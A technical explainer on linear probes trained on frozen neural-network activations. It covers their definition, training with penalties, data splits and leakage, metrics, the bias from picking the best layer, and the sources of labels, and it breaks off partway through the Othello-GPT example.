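# Linear probes on frozen neural network activations: how they are trained, what they predict, and what ceiling accuracy means

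## What a linear probe is

A linear probe is a small statistical model that predicts some property of an input, such as whether a word is a noun, from the numbers a neural network computes internally while processing that input. Training the probe leaves the network unchanged. Researchers use probes to find out what information is available at different points inside a network. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) count them among the most widely used tools for this purpose in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying network internals.

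The method usually yields a single figure, the percentage of correct predictions on examples not used to train the probe. This figure is easy to obtain, so most of the difficulty is in working out what it is evidence for.

### Activations, tokens and frozen weights

A neural network processes its input in a series of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using weights (numbers set during training), usually applies a simple nonlinear function, and passes the new list to the next layer. The list that a layer produces for a given input is its activation. A list of d numbers is also a vector, a point in d-dimensional space, and much of the reasoning about probes uses the geometry of that space. In practice d is large. For example, *Type and Complexity Signals in Multilingual Question Representations* (2025) describes probes on a 12-layer language model whose vectors have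 768 entries.

Most current language models are transformers, which keep a separate vector for every position in the text. Each layer adds its output to each vector, so the activation at any depth is the input vector plus everything the layers have added so far (Barez et al.). Some of those additions carry information from other positions, so the activation for "bank" at layer 10 depends on the rest of the text as well as on the word. A probing experiment therefore has to specify both a layer and a position.

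Linguists distinguish a word type, the word in the abstract, from a word token, one occurrence of it. "The dog chased the cat" has five word tokens and four word types, because "the" occurs twice. A transformer will generally compute different activations for the two occurrences. (Engineers also use "token" for the word fragments into which a language model cuts its text, which is a different sense.)

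Freezing a network means holding its weights fixed, whereas ordinary training adjusts them a little after each batch of examples. Training a probe on a frozen network therefore can't change the activations the probe depends on. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) blocked the training signal from the probe to the network. For networks that had finished training, they also suggested running the network over the data once and saving the activations. This works only because a frozen network produces the same activations for the same input every time. One of their networks could process about 100 images a second, while saved activations could be read from disk at about 6,000 a second.

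In the strict sense of "frozen", nothing upstream of the probe is trainable, but some papers use the word more loosely. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) uses "frozen linear probe" for a setup that fixes the transformer layers but trains the input word vectors along with the probe, because the task format uses a separator that the model had not been trained on in that role. The paper also reports a stricter version that trains only the separator's vector and the probe.

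### The definition, with an example by hand

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, write the linear probe as softmax(Ah + b). Here h is the frozen activation, A is a table of numbers with one row per label and one column per entry of h, and b holds one extra number per label. Ah + b gives each label a score. The softmax function raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum, which turns the scores into probabilities that sum to 1. Training adjusts only A and b. If the target is a quantity rather than a category, the probe omits the softmax and is an ordinary linear regression.

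Suppose a toy network has activations with two entries, the labels are "noun" and "verb", and training has settled on these values:

| Label | Row of A | Entry of b |
|---|---|---|
| noun | (1, −1) | 0 |
| verb | (−1, 1) | 1 |

A word with activation (2, 1) gets a noun score of 2 − 1 + 0 = 1 and a verb score of −2 + 1 + 1 = 0. Softmax gives "noun" a probability of e¹/(e¹ + e⁰), about 0.73, and "verb" about 0.27, so the probe predicts a noun. A word with activation (1, 2) scores −1 for noun and 2 for verb, so the probe predicts a verb, with a probability of about 0.95. The two scores are equal when the first entry exceeds the second by 0.5. The points where this happens form a straight line, with predicted nouns on one side and predicted verbs on the other. Training the probe tilts and shifts this line.

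Real probes differ from this one mainly in size. For an activation with 768 entries and the 45 part-of-speech tags that Hewitt and Liang used, A and b would together hold 34,605 numbers. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) injected one of nine sentences into a language model's internal computation and trained a nine-way probe to identify the sentence from the activation at the last position of the prompt, several layers after the injection.

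### Entropy, cross-entropy and mutual information

Training a probe requires a measure of how bad a prediction is. The standard measure comes from information theory, as do two related quantities that appear often in the probing literature. We can define all three using coin flips.

The entropy of a random outcome, H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), is its average unpredictability. It is 1 bit for a fair coin and about 0.47 bits for a coin that lands heads nine times in ten. Cross-entropy, −Σ p(x) log₂ q(x), is the average penalty for forecasting with probabilities q when the true ones are p. For the biased coin, a fifty-fifty forecast has a cross-entropy of 1 bit per flip, while a correct forecast has 0.47. Mutual information, I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), is how much knowing Y reduces the entropy of X. If a friend reports the flips of a fair coin and gets nine in ten right, the reports provide 1 − 0.47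 = 0.53 bits per flip.

Training minimises the probe's cross-entropy over its labelled examples. In the toy case above, if the word at (2, 1) is a noun, the probe's penalty on it is −log₂ 0.73, or about 0.45 bits.

### Why the probe is linear

Alain and Bengio used linear probes rather than much more powerful models because the last layer of an ordinary image classifier is itself a linear map followed by a softmax. The earlier layers serve to transform the images so that a linear classifier can separate the classes. Fitting the same kind of classifier to an earlier layer's activations measures how separable the classes are at that point.

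The improvement across layers cannot come from added information, because each layer computes its activation from the previous one. The data processing inequality states that for any chain X → Y → Z, I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y), so processing can lose information about X but never add any. Alain and Bengio give the example of a photograph of the savannah. Whether it contains a lion is at most one bit of information, and that bit is already in the pixels. They print an image file as rows of hexadecimal code beside a readable picture of the same lion. The code contains more information, but a person cannot use it to tell whether there is a lion.

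Four points in the plane are a small example of this. Suppose the activations (0, 0) and (1, 1) have one label, (0, 1) and (1, 0) have the other, and all four are equally common. The activation determines the label, so the mutual information is one bit, but no straight line classifies more than three of the four points correctly. If the next layer adds a third entry that is 1 for (1, 1) and 0 for the rest, then the first entry plus the second, minus twice the third, is 0 for the first pair and 1 for the second, so a linear probe can classify all four correctly. The third entry is computed from the first two, so it makes the label linearly decodable without adding any information about it.

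Alain and Bengio tested this on ResNet-50, which sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. The probe's error was 0.99 on the input, 0.94 after the first block of layers and 0.31 after the last, and over the sixteen blocks it rose only once, by 0.01. Some of that drop may come from later probes having more inputs. To keep the probes small, they pooled each channel of the image to a single number, which gave the probe on the input three numbers and the probe on the last block 2,048. But the error also fell between blocks of equal width (from 0.77 to 0.51 over the six with 1,024 channels), so width can't be the whole explanation. In a small digit-recognition network, the layers' random weights reduced the probe's error from 8% to 2% even before training.

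Probe accuracy does not always rise steadily with depth. Hewitt and Liang probed ELMo, a 2018 language model, for parts of speech and got 97.2% accuracy on its first contextual layer and 96.6% on its second. In *Type and Complexity Signals*, probes recognised question type best at layer 5 of 12 for English and layer 2 for Arabic, though those probes were small neural networks, not linear ones. Alain and Bengio saw a steady rise, but they probed for the classes that their networks were learning to output. There is a clear reason to expect the last layer to do best only when the probe has that kind of target.

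Linear probes have practical advantages too. Fitting one is a convex problem, so training cannot get stuck in a false minimum and a low score is unlikely to be an accident of optimisation. A linear model can also compute comparatively little on its own. The standard objection is that a network may encode a property nonlinearly, in which case a linear probe will miss it and a low score is weak evidence that the information is absent. How often this happens is an open empirical question. Barez and colleagues review the hypothesis that networks represent concepts as directions in activation space, cite a fair number of counterexamples, and conclude that it is a useful approximation in some settings. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) tries to explain the success of linear readouts in deep nonlinear networks through constraints that the architecture imposes.

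### Thermometers and craftspeople

Researchers in language processing independently arrived at the same method in the same year, 2016. Xing Shi, Inkit Padhi and Kevin Knight used it to examine whether a translation network learns the syntax of its source language. Ettinger, Elgohary and Resnik (2016), in *Probing for semantic evidence of composition by means of simple classification tasks*, applied it to vectors that represent whole sentences and compared the approach to how neuroscientists decode brain activity.

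Ettinger and colleagues tested three ways of turning a sentence into a vector. Two averaged the vectors of the words, and the third, Skip-Thought, used a network that retains some word order. A logistic regression, which is a linear probe, was first trained to detect whether the sentence contained the word "school". It scored 100% on all three, so this task did not distinguish the methods. The second task was to tell sentences in which the school does something from sentences in which something happens to the school. The two averages scored 48% and 49%, no better than guessing, and Skip-Thought scored 91%, as expected, since an average ignores word order.

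Alain and Bengio compared probes to thermometers, placed at many points in a network to take readings without disturbing it. The comparison fits some of their results. For example, they successfully trained a 128-layer network that they had deliberately designed badly, with a shortcut around the first half. Probes then showed that no useful signal was passing through the bypassed half, which nobody could have seen from the network's final error.

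Unlike a thermometer, a probe learns from what it measures. Alain and Bengio warned that a probe with too many inputs might fit even random labels, which would make its readings meaningless. Hewitt and Liang focused on this problem and compared the probe to a craftsperson, whose product depends on skill as well as material. They trained probes to predict which word each word in a sentence depends on grammatically. On ELMo's first layer, a simple bilinear probe reached 89.0% accuracy and a small neural network reached 92.3%. Both used the same activations, so the 3.3-point difference comes from the choice of probe. Hewitt and Liang also devised control tasks, with random labels that no network could have learned beforehand, to estimate how much a probe can do by itself.

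The craftsperson comparison seems better for most purposes because it also accounts for the input. *Designing and Interpreting Probes* (2019), the blog post that accompanies Hewitt and Liang's paper, points out that if an activation preserves the whole sentence, a strong enough probe can recover anything that could be worked out from the sentence itself. Similarly, a neural network's ability to label objects in a photograph doesn't show that the camera recognised them. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding* also takes the input into account, attributing decodable information to the model's parameters and inputs together.

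The central question about probing is when a high score is evidence about the network, and when it is evidence about the input or the probe. Whether the network uses the information is a separate question. A score can be evidence about the network even when the label can be read directly from the input. In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026), probes predicted the number at a given position in a short sequence from the single vector that a recurrent network holds after reading the whole sequence. They were nearly perfect on simple recurrent networks and less accurate, at some positions, on two more elaborate designs. The input always contained the answer, but the scores differed according to what each kind of network had kept in a linearly decodable form.

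## Training and testing a linear probe

A probe's score must accurately measure the probe's performance before it can be evidence about the network. To train and test a probe, a researcher runs the frozen network on labelled inputs and stores the activations. The researcher then picks a position and candidate layers, standardises the activations, fits a probe at each layer, uses validation data to choose the penalty and the layer, and reports the score once on test data. These steps are simple, but several can produce a high score for reasons unrelated to the network. The most common cause is how the researcher splits the data.

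### From labelled inputs to stored activations

Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) follow this whole procedure in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*. They test whether language models represent grammaticality separately from likelihood, since a grammatical sentence can be less probable than a common mistake. They used 50,000 sentences from the Wall Street Journal and Project Gutenberg books as grammatical examples. They then made ungrammatical versions of the same sentences by inserting one to five random words, deleting one to five words, or shuffling five consecutive words. Labels made this way take little effort to produce but are imperfect. Claude Opus 4.6 judged 5,000 sentences of each kind and agreed with about 94% of the labels.

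The researcher next chooses which positions to take activations from. In a language model that reads from left to right, the activation at a position depends only on the text up to that point, so only the last position can reflect the whole sentence. Wang and colleagues therefore stored the activation at the last token, usually a punctuation mark. For a property of individual words, such as part of speech, the natural choice is one activation per word token. A researcher can also average over positions. Ruiz, Tuytelaars and colleagues (2026) did this in *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough* with a robot-control model whose input mixes camera images and language. Averaging gives a vector of fixed size for any input, but it discards order and dilutes the information at any single position.

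Researchers usually store every layer's activations, fit a separate probe to each layer, and pick one later. This can be impractical for very wide layers. Some early layers of the image classifier Inception v3 have a few million entries, so Alain and Bengio fitted their probes to a fixed random subset of the entries. Software can also make layers less comparable than they look. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (Yen, 2026) found that the library it used returns the last layer of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct only after an extra normalisation step. The average length of the activation vector drops from 393 at layer 27 to 273 at layer 28, so a probe on layer 28 receives activations on a different scale.

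Entries within a layer can also differ in scale. An entry that ranges from −100 to 100 needs only a small weight to affect the probe's output, while one that ranges from −0.1 to 0.1 needs a large weight. The penalty described below discourages large weights, so without standardising it would bias the probe towards entries with large ranges. The usual remedy is z-scoring, which subtracts each entry's mean and divides by its standard deviation. Wang and colleagues computed the means and standard deviations on the training examples alone and applied them unchanged to the held-out examples, so that no information about those examples entered the fit.

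### Fitting the direction

For a target with two labels, the standard choice is logistic regression with an L2 penalty. It finds the weights w and offset b that minimise

−(1/N) Σ [yᵢ log σ(w·hᵢ + b) + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − σ(w·hᵢ + b))] + α‖w‖²

Here hᵢ is the activation for example i, yᵢ is its label (1 or 0), σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns a score z into a probability, and ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. The sum over examples is the cross-entropy from the previous section. With two labels, this probe is equivalent to the softmax probe, and w is the difference between the two rows of A. In the noun and verb example, w = (2, −2) and b = −1, so the word at (2, 1) has a score of 1 and a probability of σ(1) ≈ 0.73, as before.

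If a hyperplane separates the training examties perfectly, doubling w and b makes every prediction more confident and lowers the cross-entropy, so without a penalty the weights would grow forever. With a penalty, there is a single best solution, and α controls how closely the probe can fit individual examples. (Penalties like this, called weight decay in deep learning, and limits on the rank of A are also ways to raise selectivity; see the section on control tasks.) Wang and colleagues tried eight values of α, doubling from 1/4 to 32. Some software instead uses a setting C, where smaller rather than larger values mean a stronger penalty. *Masked by Consensus* (2026), a study of whether models hold private knowledge about the correctness of their own answers, reports C values of 0.01 or 0.1.

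An L1 penalty sums the absolute values of the weights instead of their squares, which drives most weights to exactly zero. Wang and colleagues used it to find how few entries a probe needs. They joined the activations of all layers into one vector, selected about ten entries with the L1 penalty, and refitted an L2 probe on those. This probe still worked well on their main benchmark. Random subsets of entries also did better than one might expect, so the result does not mean that grammaticality is encoded in only ten entries.

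For a continuous target the counterpart is ridge regression, which minimises Σ(yᵢ − w·hᵢ − b)² + λ‖w‖². It has a closed-form solution. If H is the table of training activations with one row per example, and we first subtract the mean from each column of H and from y, then

w = (HᵀH + λI)⁻¹Hᵀy

where I is the identity matrix, and b is the mean label minus w times the mean activation. With a single entry this reduces to Σhy/(Σh² + λ). Take three examples with h = −1, 0, 1 and y = −2, 0, 2. Without a penalty the slope is 4/2 = 2, and with λ = 2 it shrinks to 4/4 = 1. When the activation has more entries than there are examples, HᵀH has no inverse and infinitely many solutions fit the training data perfectly. Adding λI restores a unique answer. Wang and colleagues used ridge regression to predict the log-probability that a model assigns to a sentence, with the same grid of eight penalties. Ruiz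 and colleagues set the penalty to zero, which is ordinary least squares.

The simplest method is to compute the average activation for each label, μ₀ and μ₁, and use the difference-of-means direction, w = μ₁ − μ₀. The natural threshold is midway between the two averages. This method has no penalty to tune and is hard to overfit, so it suits small datasets. It is also convenient when a researcher wants the direction itself, for instance to add it to the network's activations.

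The difference-of-means probe can fail because it ignores how the entries of the activation vary together. Suppose two examples with label 1 have activations (1, 0) and (4, 3), and two with label 0 have (0, 0) and (3, 3). The difference of means is (1, 0), so the score is just the first entry. The label-1 examples score 1 and 4, the others score 0 and 3, and the midpoint threshold of 2 gets half of them wrong. Logistic regression can use the first entry minus the second, which equals the label in all four examples. It is therefore the better choice when there is enough data to estimate such relations and the question is whether the label is linearly decodable at all. In Yen's data (described below in the discussion of pairs), logistic probes scored between 0.96 and 1.00 across layers and the difference-of-means direction between 0.86 and 1.00, on a scale where 0.5 is chance.

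### Validation and test data

Researchers can't choose α from the training loss, because it is always lowest with the weakest penalty. They therefore divide the data into a training set to fit the weights, a validation (or development) set to choose the settings, and a test set to compute the reported score.

Wang and colleagues used 80% of their synthetic sentences for training and 20% for validation. For each layer they kept the α with the best validation score, then chose the best layer, which was layer 10 of 16 in the smallest model and layer 18 of 42 in the largest. They tested the probes on BLiMP, CoLA and SyntaxGym, three existing benchmarks of acceptable and unacceptable sentences. This is a stricter test than a random slice of the synthetic data, because natural grammatical errors rarely look like five shuffled words. On CoLA, the probe for Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.81 to 0.82 (95% interval),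 compared with 0.68 to 0.70 for the model's own sentence probabilities. On SyntaxGym, the probe scored 0.61 to 0.66 and the sentence probabilities 0.51 to 0.55.

When a dataset is too small to hold out that many examples, researchers use cross-validation. They divide the data into k parts (folds), train on all but one, test on the one left out, and repeat until every fold has been the test fold. If they also use the same folds to choose the penalty, the score is no longer independent of that choice. Nested cross-validation avoids this. *Masked by Consensus* uses ten outer folds for the score and, within the training part of each, a separate three-fold cross-validation to choose between the two values of C. This adds six fits per outer fold, which is practical because linear models are quick to fit.

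Alain and Bengio thought the validation loss was more meaningful than the training loss, but acknowledged that it might not be easy to track in every setup. For a linear probe on a modern language model, using the training loss instead is much harder to justify, because the training score may be completely uninformative.

### Why training accuracy is worthless in high dimensions

Thomas Cover's counting theorem, published in 1965, gives the number of ways of labelling a set of points that a linear classifier can fit perfectly. An earlier version is in his *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units* (1964), where he credits several others with proofs of the same result and traces one of the arguments to the geometer Schläfli.

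Take p points in N dimensions, in general position, meaning that any N or fewer of them are linearly independent. There are 2ᵖ ways to give each point one of two labels. The number of labellings that a hyperplane through the origin can separate is

C(p, N) = 2 × [the sum of (p − 1 choose i) for i from 0 to N − 1]

Orhan (2014) gives a short proof in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*. The proof adds one new point to p existing ones. Every separable labelling of the old points extends to the new point in at least one way. It extends in both ways if some separating hyperplane passes through the new point, because a tiny tilt then puts the point on either side. Requiring the hyperplane to pass through a given point removes one dimension, so this happens for C(p, N − 1) labellings. So C(p + 1, N) = C(p, N) + C(p, N − 1), and applying this rule repeatedly produces the formula.

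If a probe has an offset b, its hyperplane need not pass through the origin. The formula still applies if we append a constant 1 to every activation, which turns b into one more weight and makes N the number of entries plus one. For the four points in the plane from the previous section, N = 3, and the formula gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 separable labellings out of 16. The other two are the labelling from that section that the linear probe could not fit, and its reverse.

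Dividing the formula by 2ᵖ gives the fraction of labellings that are separable, which equals the probability of getting at most N − 1 heads in p − 1 flips of a fair coin. If a model has 4,096 entries per activation, N = 4,097, so the limit is 4,096 heads. With 4,097 or fewer points in general position, there are at most 4,096 flips, so the limit can't be exceeded and every labelling is separable. With 8,194 points, there are 8,193 flips, and by symmetry the probability is exactly one half. The fraction falls sharply near 8,194 points, from about 98.5% at 8,000 to about 1.2% at 8,400.

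So a probe trained on 4,000 activations of this size can reach 100% training accuracy even if the labels are random. Datasets this small are common. Yen trained each of his probes on 852 activations with several thousand entries each. Wang and colleagues had up to 80,000 training sentences, about twenty times the number of weights in their largest single-layer probes, so those probes could not have separated random labels. Even then, training accuracy would have overstated performance somewhat. Their L1 probes on all layers joined had over 130,000 weights in the larger models, more than the number of sentences, so without the L1 penalty those probes could have fitted random labels too.

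Cover also calculated how often a new point is ambiguous, meaning that some hyperplanes that separate the training points put it on one side and others put it on the other. For random labels in this example, his formula gives a probability of about 98% even after 8,194 separable training points. Real probes can generalise from far fewer examples because real categories tend to cluster and training methods tend to put the boundary in the middle of the gap, two factors that Cover's result for random labels leaves out.

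Real activations are probably not in general position either. *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (Häberle and Bölcskei, 2026) points out that this assumption usually fails when data concentrate on a low-dimensional structure, and extends the theorem to such cases. Most labellings then stop being separable at twice the smallest dimension that the parts of the structure span, rather than twice the dimension of the surrounding space. If activations with 4,096 entries all lay in a single 500-dimensional subspace, the halfway point would be near 1,000 examples. It therefore makes sense to treat 4,097 and 8,194 as upper figures for a model of this width. The practical advice doesn't change, because nobody knows the effective dimension in advance and accuracy on held-out data shows directly whether the probe generalises.

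### What to keep out of the training set

Held-out examples guard against memorisation only if they differ from the training examples in relevant ways. A random split keeps the held-out examples themselves out of the training set, but very similar examples may still be in it.

If the data for a part-of-speech probe are split randomly by word token, a word like "dog" will occur in both the training and test sets. The activations for "dog" resemble one another, so the probe can learn that this region of activation space means "noun" without finding any direction that marks nouns in general. Suppose 95% of test tokens belong to word types that also occur in training, and the probe gets 98% of those right but only 60% of the rest. Its overall accuracy is 96.1%, which hides the poor performance on unseen types. A type-disjoint split, which puts all tokens of a word type in the same set, would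 reveal it. This split is a harsh test for some categories, since English has only a few dozen determiners and holding out "the" and "a" removes most of the examples. Reporting accuracy separately for seen and unseen types is often more informative than using either split alone.

Templates cause a similar problem. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) uses 340 contexts, built from professions, traits and activities, and fills each with a pair of contrasting markers such as "man" and "woman". With random folds, the same profession in the same sentence frame could appear in both the training and test data. The study therefore assigns each context, with both members of its pair, to a single fold. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026), which probes how models assign blame, uses a stricter split for some of its data, holding out whole types of scenario. It also trains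 the Chinese and English probes separately, so that a translation of a held-out scenario cannot appear in the training data.

Splitting pairs between the training and test sets can also lower a probe's score. Yen studied a language model that breaks biographies into single claims and sometimes replaces a deliberately altered year with the one it memorized. He trained his probe on a separate dataset in which every question appears twice, once with a passage that contradicts the known answer and once with a passage that agrees with it. When he split the rows at random, one version often went into the training set and its near copy, with the opposite label, into the test set. Accuracy at layer 8 was 24.4%, below the 50% expected from guessing. When he kept both versions in the same set, it was 56%. A score well below chance is a useful sign of leakage.

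Leakage may also occur when training and test examples mention the same person or thing. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) describes hallucination detectors for questions about scientists, with several questions per person. One detector, a small neural network, scored 0.904 with a random split and 0.765 when all questions about a person stayed together. Another method's score fell only from 0.917 to 0.908. The evaluations also differed in that the random version used a single held-out set and the grouped version used cross-validation. A linear probe might overfit less than a neural network. Even so, the unequal drops suggest that entity leakage can change which method looks best.

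Exact duplicates in different folds are the extreme case of leakage. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) reports a control in which two models had been fine-tuned on random splits of unrelated data. A probe should have had little basis for distinguishing them, but it scored close to 1.0. Some activation vectors in different folds were identical to the last bit. Keeping each cluster of duplicates in one fold removed the leak.

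Testing a probe on randomly chosen positions in a sequence can inflate its score, because neighbouring positions are alike. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) feeds models long sequences from a random process with hidden states, and uses linear probes to predict the probabilities that an ideal observer would assign to those states. The main experiment trains the probes on a random 20% of positions, so most test positions have a training position close by. The study then repeats the evaluation with contiguous blocks and with entirely new sequences. Over 240 combinations of model and process, the median R² (a score defined below, with 1 for perfect prediction) was 0.986 with random positions, 0.970 with blocks and 0.976 with new sequences. The choice of split made little difference for most of these processes. But for one process that changes state very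 slowly, the scores for the model Qwen3.5-9B were 0.88, 0.64 and 0.74 respectively. The scores with blocks and new sequences also fell steadily as the process got slower, a trend that the random split had hidden.

Robot data have the same structure, with episodes in place of sequences. Within one attempt to pick up a bowl, successive camera frames show nearly the same scene, and the bowl may hardly move. If frames were split at random, a probe could predict the bowl's position by matching each test frame to neighbouring training frames. Ruiz and colleagues avoided this with five-fold cross-validation over whole episodes. They tested whether Pi0, a pretrained robot-control model, loses information about old tasks as it learns new ones, using probes that predicted the three-dimensional positions of the gripper and the object it handles. They compared probes trained and tested on familiar scenes,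 the same probes tested on altered scenes (different lighting, camera angle, layout and so on), and probes trained and tested on altered scenes.

The right split depends on the claim. If the claim is that a network marks nouns in general, the test words should be absent from the training set. A random split is enough to show only that "dog" has a recognisable activation across sentences. Running both is worthwhile when the data allow it, because the difference in accuracy measures how much the probe depended on words from the training set.

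### Choosing a metric

Accuracy means little unless it is compared with the accuracy of always guessing the most common label. In CoLA, 70.4% of the sentences are grammatical, so a classifier that labels every sentence grammatical is 70.4% accurate. In ItaCoLA, the Italian counterpart, it would be 84.4% accurate. Balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on each label, would be 50% for this classifier on both datasets. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* uses balanced accuracy because its labels have unequal frequencies.

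AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (just AUC in many papers), does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half. Perfect ranking gives 1 and chance gives 0.5. In the difference-of-means example above, the positives scored 1 and 4 and the negatives 0 and 3. Three of the four positive-negative pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75, although accuracy at the midpoint threshold was 50%. A high AUROC therefore does not guarantee that a particular threshold works, which matters if someone wants to use the probe as a detector.

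The choice of metric can reverse a result. BLiMP consists of pairs of sentences that differ minimally, one grammatical and one not, such as "The cats licked themselves" and "The cats licked itself". A method can be scored by how often it ranks the grammatical sentence above its partner, or by AUROC over all grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. On the Dutch version, the sentence probabilities of Llama-3.1-8B ranked 84% of the pairs correctly, compared with 77% for the grammaticality probe of Wang and colleagues, but the probe had the higher AUROC, 0.65 to 0.62. Sentence length and rare words make sentence probabilities a poor guide to grammar, but comparing sentences within a pair cancels most of this effect. Both metrics are valid, so a claim that the probe is better should specify which one was used.

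For continuous targets the usual metric is R², one minus the probe's squared error divided by the squared error from always predicting the mean:

R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

A perfect probe has an R² of 1, and always guessing the mean gives an R² of 0. On held-out data, R² has no lower limit, because a probe's predictions can be arbitrarily worse than the mean. When Ruiz and colleagues took probes trained on familiar scenes and tested them on altered ones, the median R² for object position was about −1.32 at one extraction point and −3.33 at another. An R² of −3.33 means the squared error is 4.33 times as large as that from guessing the mean. They plot such values as −1 to keep the graphs readable, so the graphs understate the failures.

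Despite these negative scores, new probes trained on the altered scenes could still decode the information in most cases, though not as well as probes on the familiar scenes. For object position, the transferred probe was the worst of the three in 92.9% of comparisons. Ruiz and colleagues conclude that the information is still linearly decodable but along different directions. That seems plausible, but the lack of a penalty on the weights may explain part of the drop. Unpenalised weights can be very large in directions that hardly vary in training, and they then produce extreme predictions when those directions do vary. The results also come from one model and a single training run, and a few conditions had only four scenes.

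R² also depends on how much the target varies. Wang and colleagues predicted log-probabilities with an R² between 0.51 and 0.73, depending on the model and on whether they used every token or only the last. They note that the targets vary less at the last token, which can lower R² even if the typical error stays the same.

### Seeds, intervals and the best of many layers

Fitting a linear probe is a convex problem, so changing the optimiser's random seed barely affects the result. Repeating the fit with different seeds is useful when the seed changes the data, such as the training split or the generated text. Yen refitted his probes on 20 different training splits, and the standard deviation of the score at a given layer was between 0.01 and 0.10. At the upper end of that range, a difference of 0.05 between two layers in a single run could be due to the choice of split alone.

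A confidence interval expresses the uncertainty from having a limited test set. For accuracy a on n independent examples, the standard error is √(a(1 − a)/n), so 90% accuracy on 200 examples has a 95% interval of roughly four points either way. For AUROC, researchers often use the bootstrap, which resamples the test examples with replacement many times and recomputes the score each time. Related examples, such as several claims by one person, should be resampled together. Yen resampled people rather than individual claims, which made little difference because his 67 positive claims came from 63 people, but with ten claims per person the interval could widen considerably. Larger test sets generally give narrower intervals. Those reported by Wang and colleagues are at most about 0.01 wide on the 134,000 sentences of BLiMP and around 0.05 wide on the 2,412 of SyntaxGym.

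None of these intervals accounts for the choice of layer. If 32 layers contain no information about the target, and the test set has 200 examples with equally common labels, each layer's accuracy averages 50%, with a standard error of 3.5 points. If the layers' scores were independent, the best of the 32 would average about 57%, and a researcher who reported only that layer would seem to have found information about the target. Adjacent layers of a transformer are similar, so the real bias is smaller, but it is always upward. It is largest when the test set is small and accuracy is near chance. When every layer scores 99%, the bias is tiny, but which layer scores best is mostly due to chance.

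The simplest fix is to choose the layer on validation data and report its score on test data, as Wang and colleagues did. They picked the best of as many as 336 probes per model, from eight penalties and up to 42 layers, so the winning validation score is slightly too high, but the benchmark scores do not have this bias. Statistical corrections can help a researcher who wants to make claims about many layers at once. One is to permute the labels many times, record the highest score over all layers each time, and check whether the real highest score exceeds nearly all of these. Another is Holm's method, which involves multiplying the smallest of 21 p-values by 21, the next smallest by 20, and so on.

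Yen applied both to layers 8 to 28. His probe distinguished claims that contradicted the biography from legitimate ones with an AUROC of 0.94, and the permutation test gave the lowest p-value it could. But on small, structured datasets an arbitrary direction can also separate the labels well, so he compared the probe with 2,000 random directions at each layer. At layer 18, the probe outperformed them with a p-value of 0.046, which rose to 0.93 after Holm's correction. At layer 28, the p-value rose from 0.001 to 0.03 and remained significant. When he drew the random directions to match the spread of the claim activations, layer 28's corrected p-value was 0.19 and no layer was significant.

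A layer chosen by held-out accuracy can still do poorly on a different test. On Yen's training task, held-out accuracy was 88% at layer 20 and 82% at layer 28. But for distinguishing claims that restored the true year from claims that copied the altered one, layer 20 had an AUROC of 0.63 and layer 28 had 0.98.

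## Choosing what the probe predicts

A held-out accuracy of 95% can be good evidence about a network when the probe predicts one target and almost none when it predicts another, depending mostly on where the label comes from. The label may be written in the input, available from a dictionary, computable from the input, known only from outside the text, or a fact about the network itself.

### Five sources of labels

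The simplest target is the identity of the token at the probed position. The input contains this label, so a high score shows only that the label is still linearly decodable at the probed layer. A low score is more interesting because it means the network has discarded the information or stored it in a form that a linear probe can't use.

Part of speech is nearly as simple. Giving each English word its most common tag is correct for most word tokens, and a probe can learn those tags from its training data if the activation identifies the word. The evidence about grammar therefore comes from words whose most common tag is wrong in context, such as "book" in "they book flights", and from words absent from the training data. Hewitt and Liang's 97.2% accuracy on ELMo is an average over easy and hard words.

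Other labels follow from the input only after some computation. In the board game Othello, the list of moves determines the position, but you can't look up a disc's colour in a table, because later moves can flip it several times. A linear probe can't replay a game by itself, so if it predicts the position accurately, the network has probably done most of the computation.

A city's coordinates cannot be computed from the text of its name, so a probe that predicts Nairobi's latitude must rely on information from the network's training or its own. A probe can memorise the positions of cities in its training set, so it must be tested on new ones. Accurate predictions for those cities are some evidence that the network's weights encode geographical knowledge. That evidence may be weaker than it looks, because a probe that only detected Portuguese spelling would place many Brazilian cities roughly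 right. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) revisits four influential probing studies, on geography, Othello, truth and user demographics, and finds that the input text alone largely explains some of their results.

Finally, the label can be a fact about the model, such as its next action or whether its answer will be right, so two models can have opposite labels for the same question. A high score could show that the model's state before it acts contains information about what it will do or how well it will do it. But these labels also correlate with features of the question (long multiplications are hard for most language models), and a probe can score well by using those features.

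### Othello: one board, two encodings

How a researcher encodes the label can determine the result, even after the label's source is settled. The best-known example comes from two studies of the same small transformer.

Othello players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board. A new disc flips any line of opposing discs that it encloses. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) describes Othello-GPT, an 8-layer transformer trained on 20 million random legal games, each given only as a list of moves. On new games, its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time. Memorised games can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when the training data excluded every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves.

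Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict whether each tile was black, white or empty. The linear probes' lowest error on any layer was 20.4%, not much better than the 26.7% that the same kind of probe reached on an untrained network. A probe with one hidden layer got the error down to 1.7%. They concluded that if the network represents the board, it does not do so in a simple linear way.

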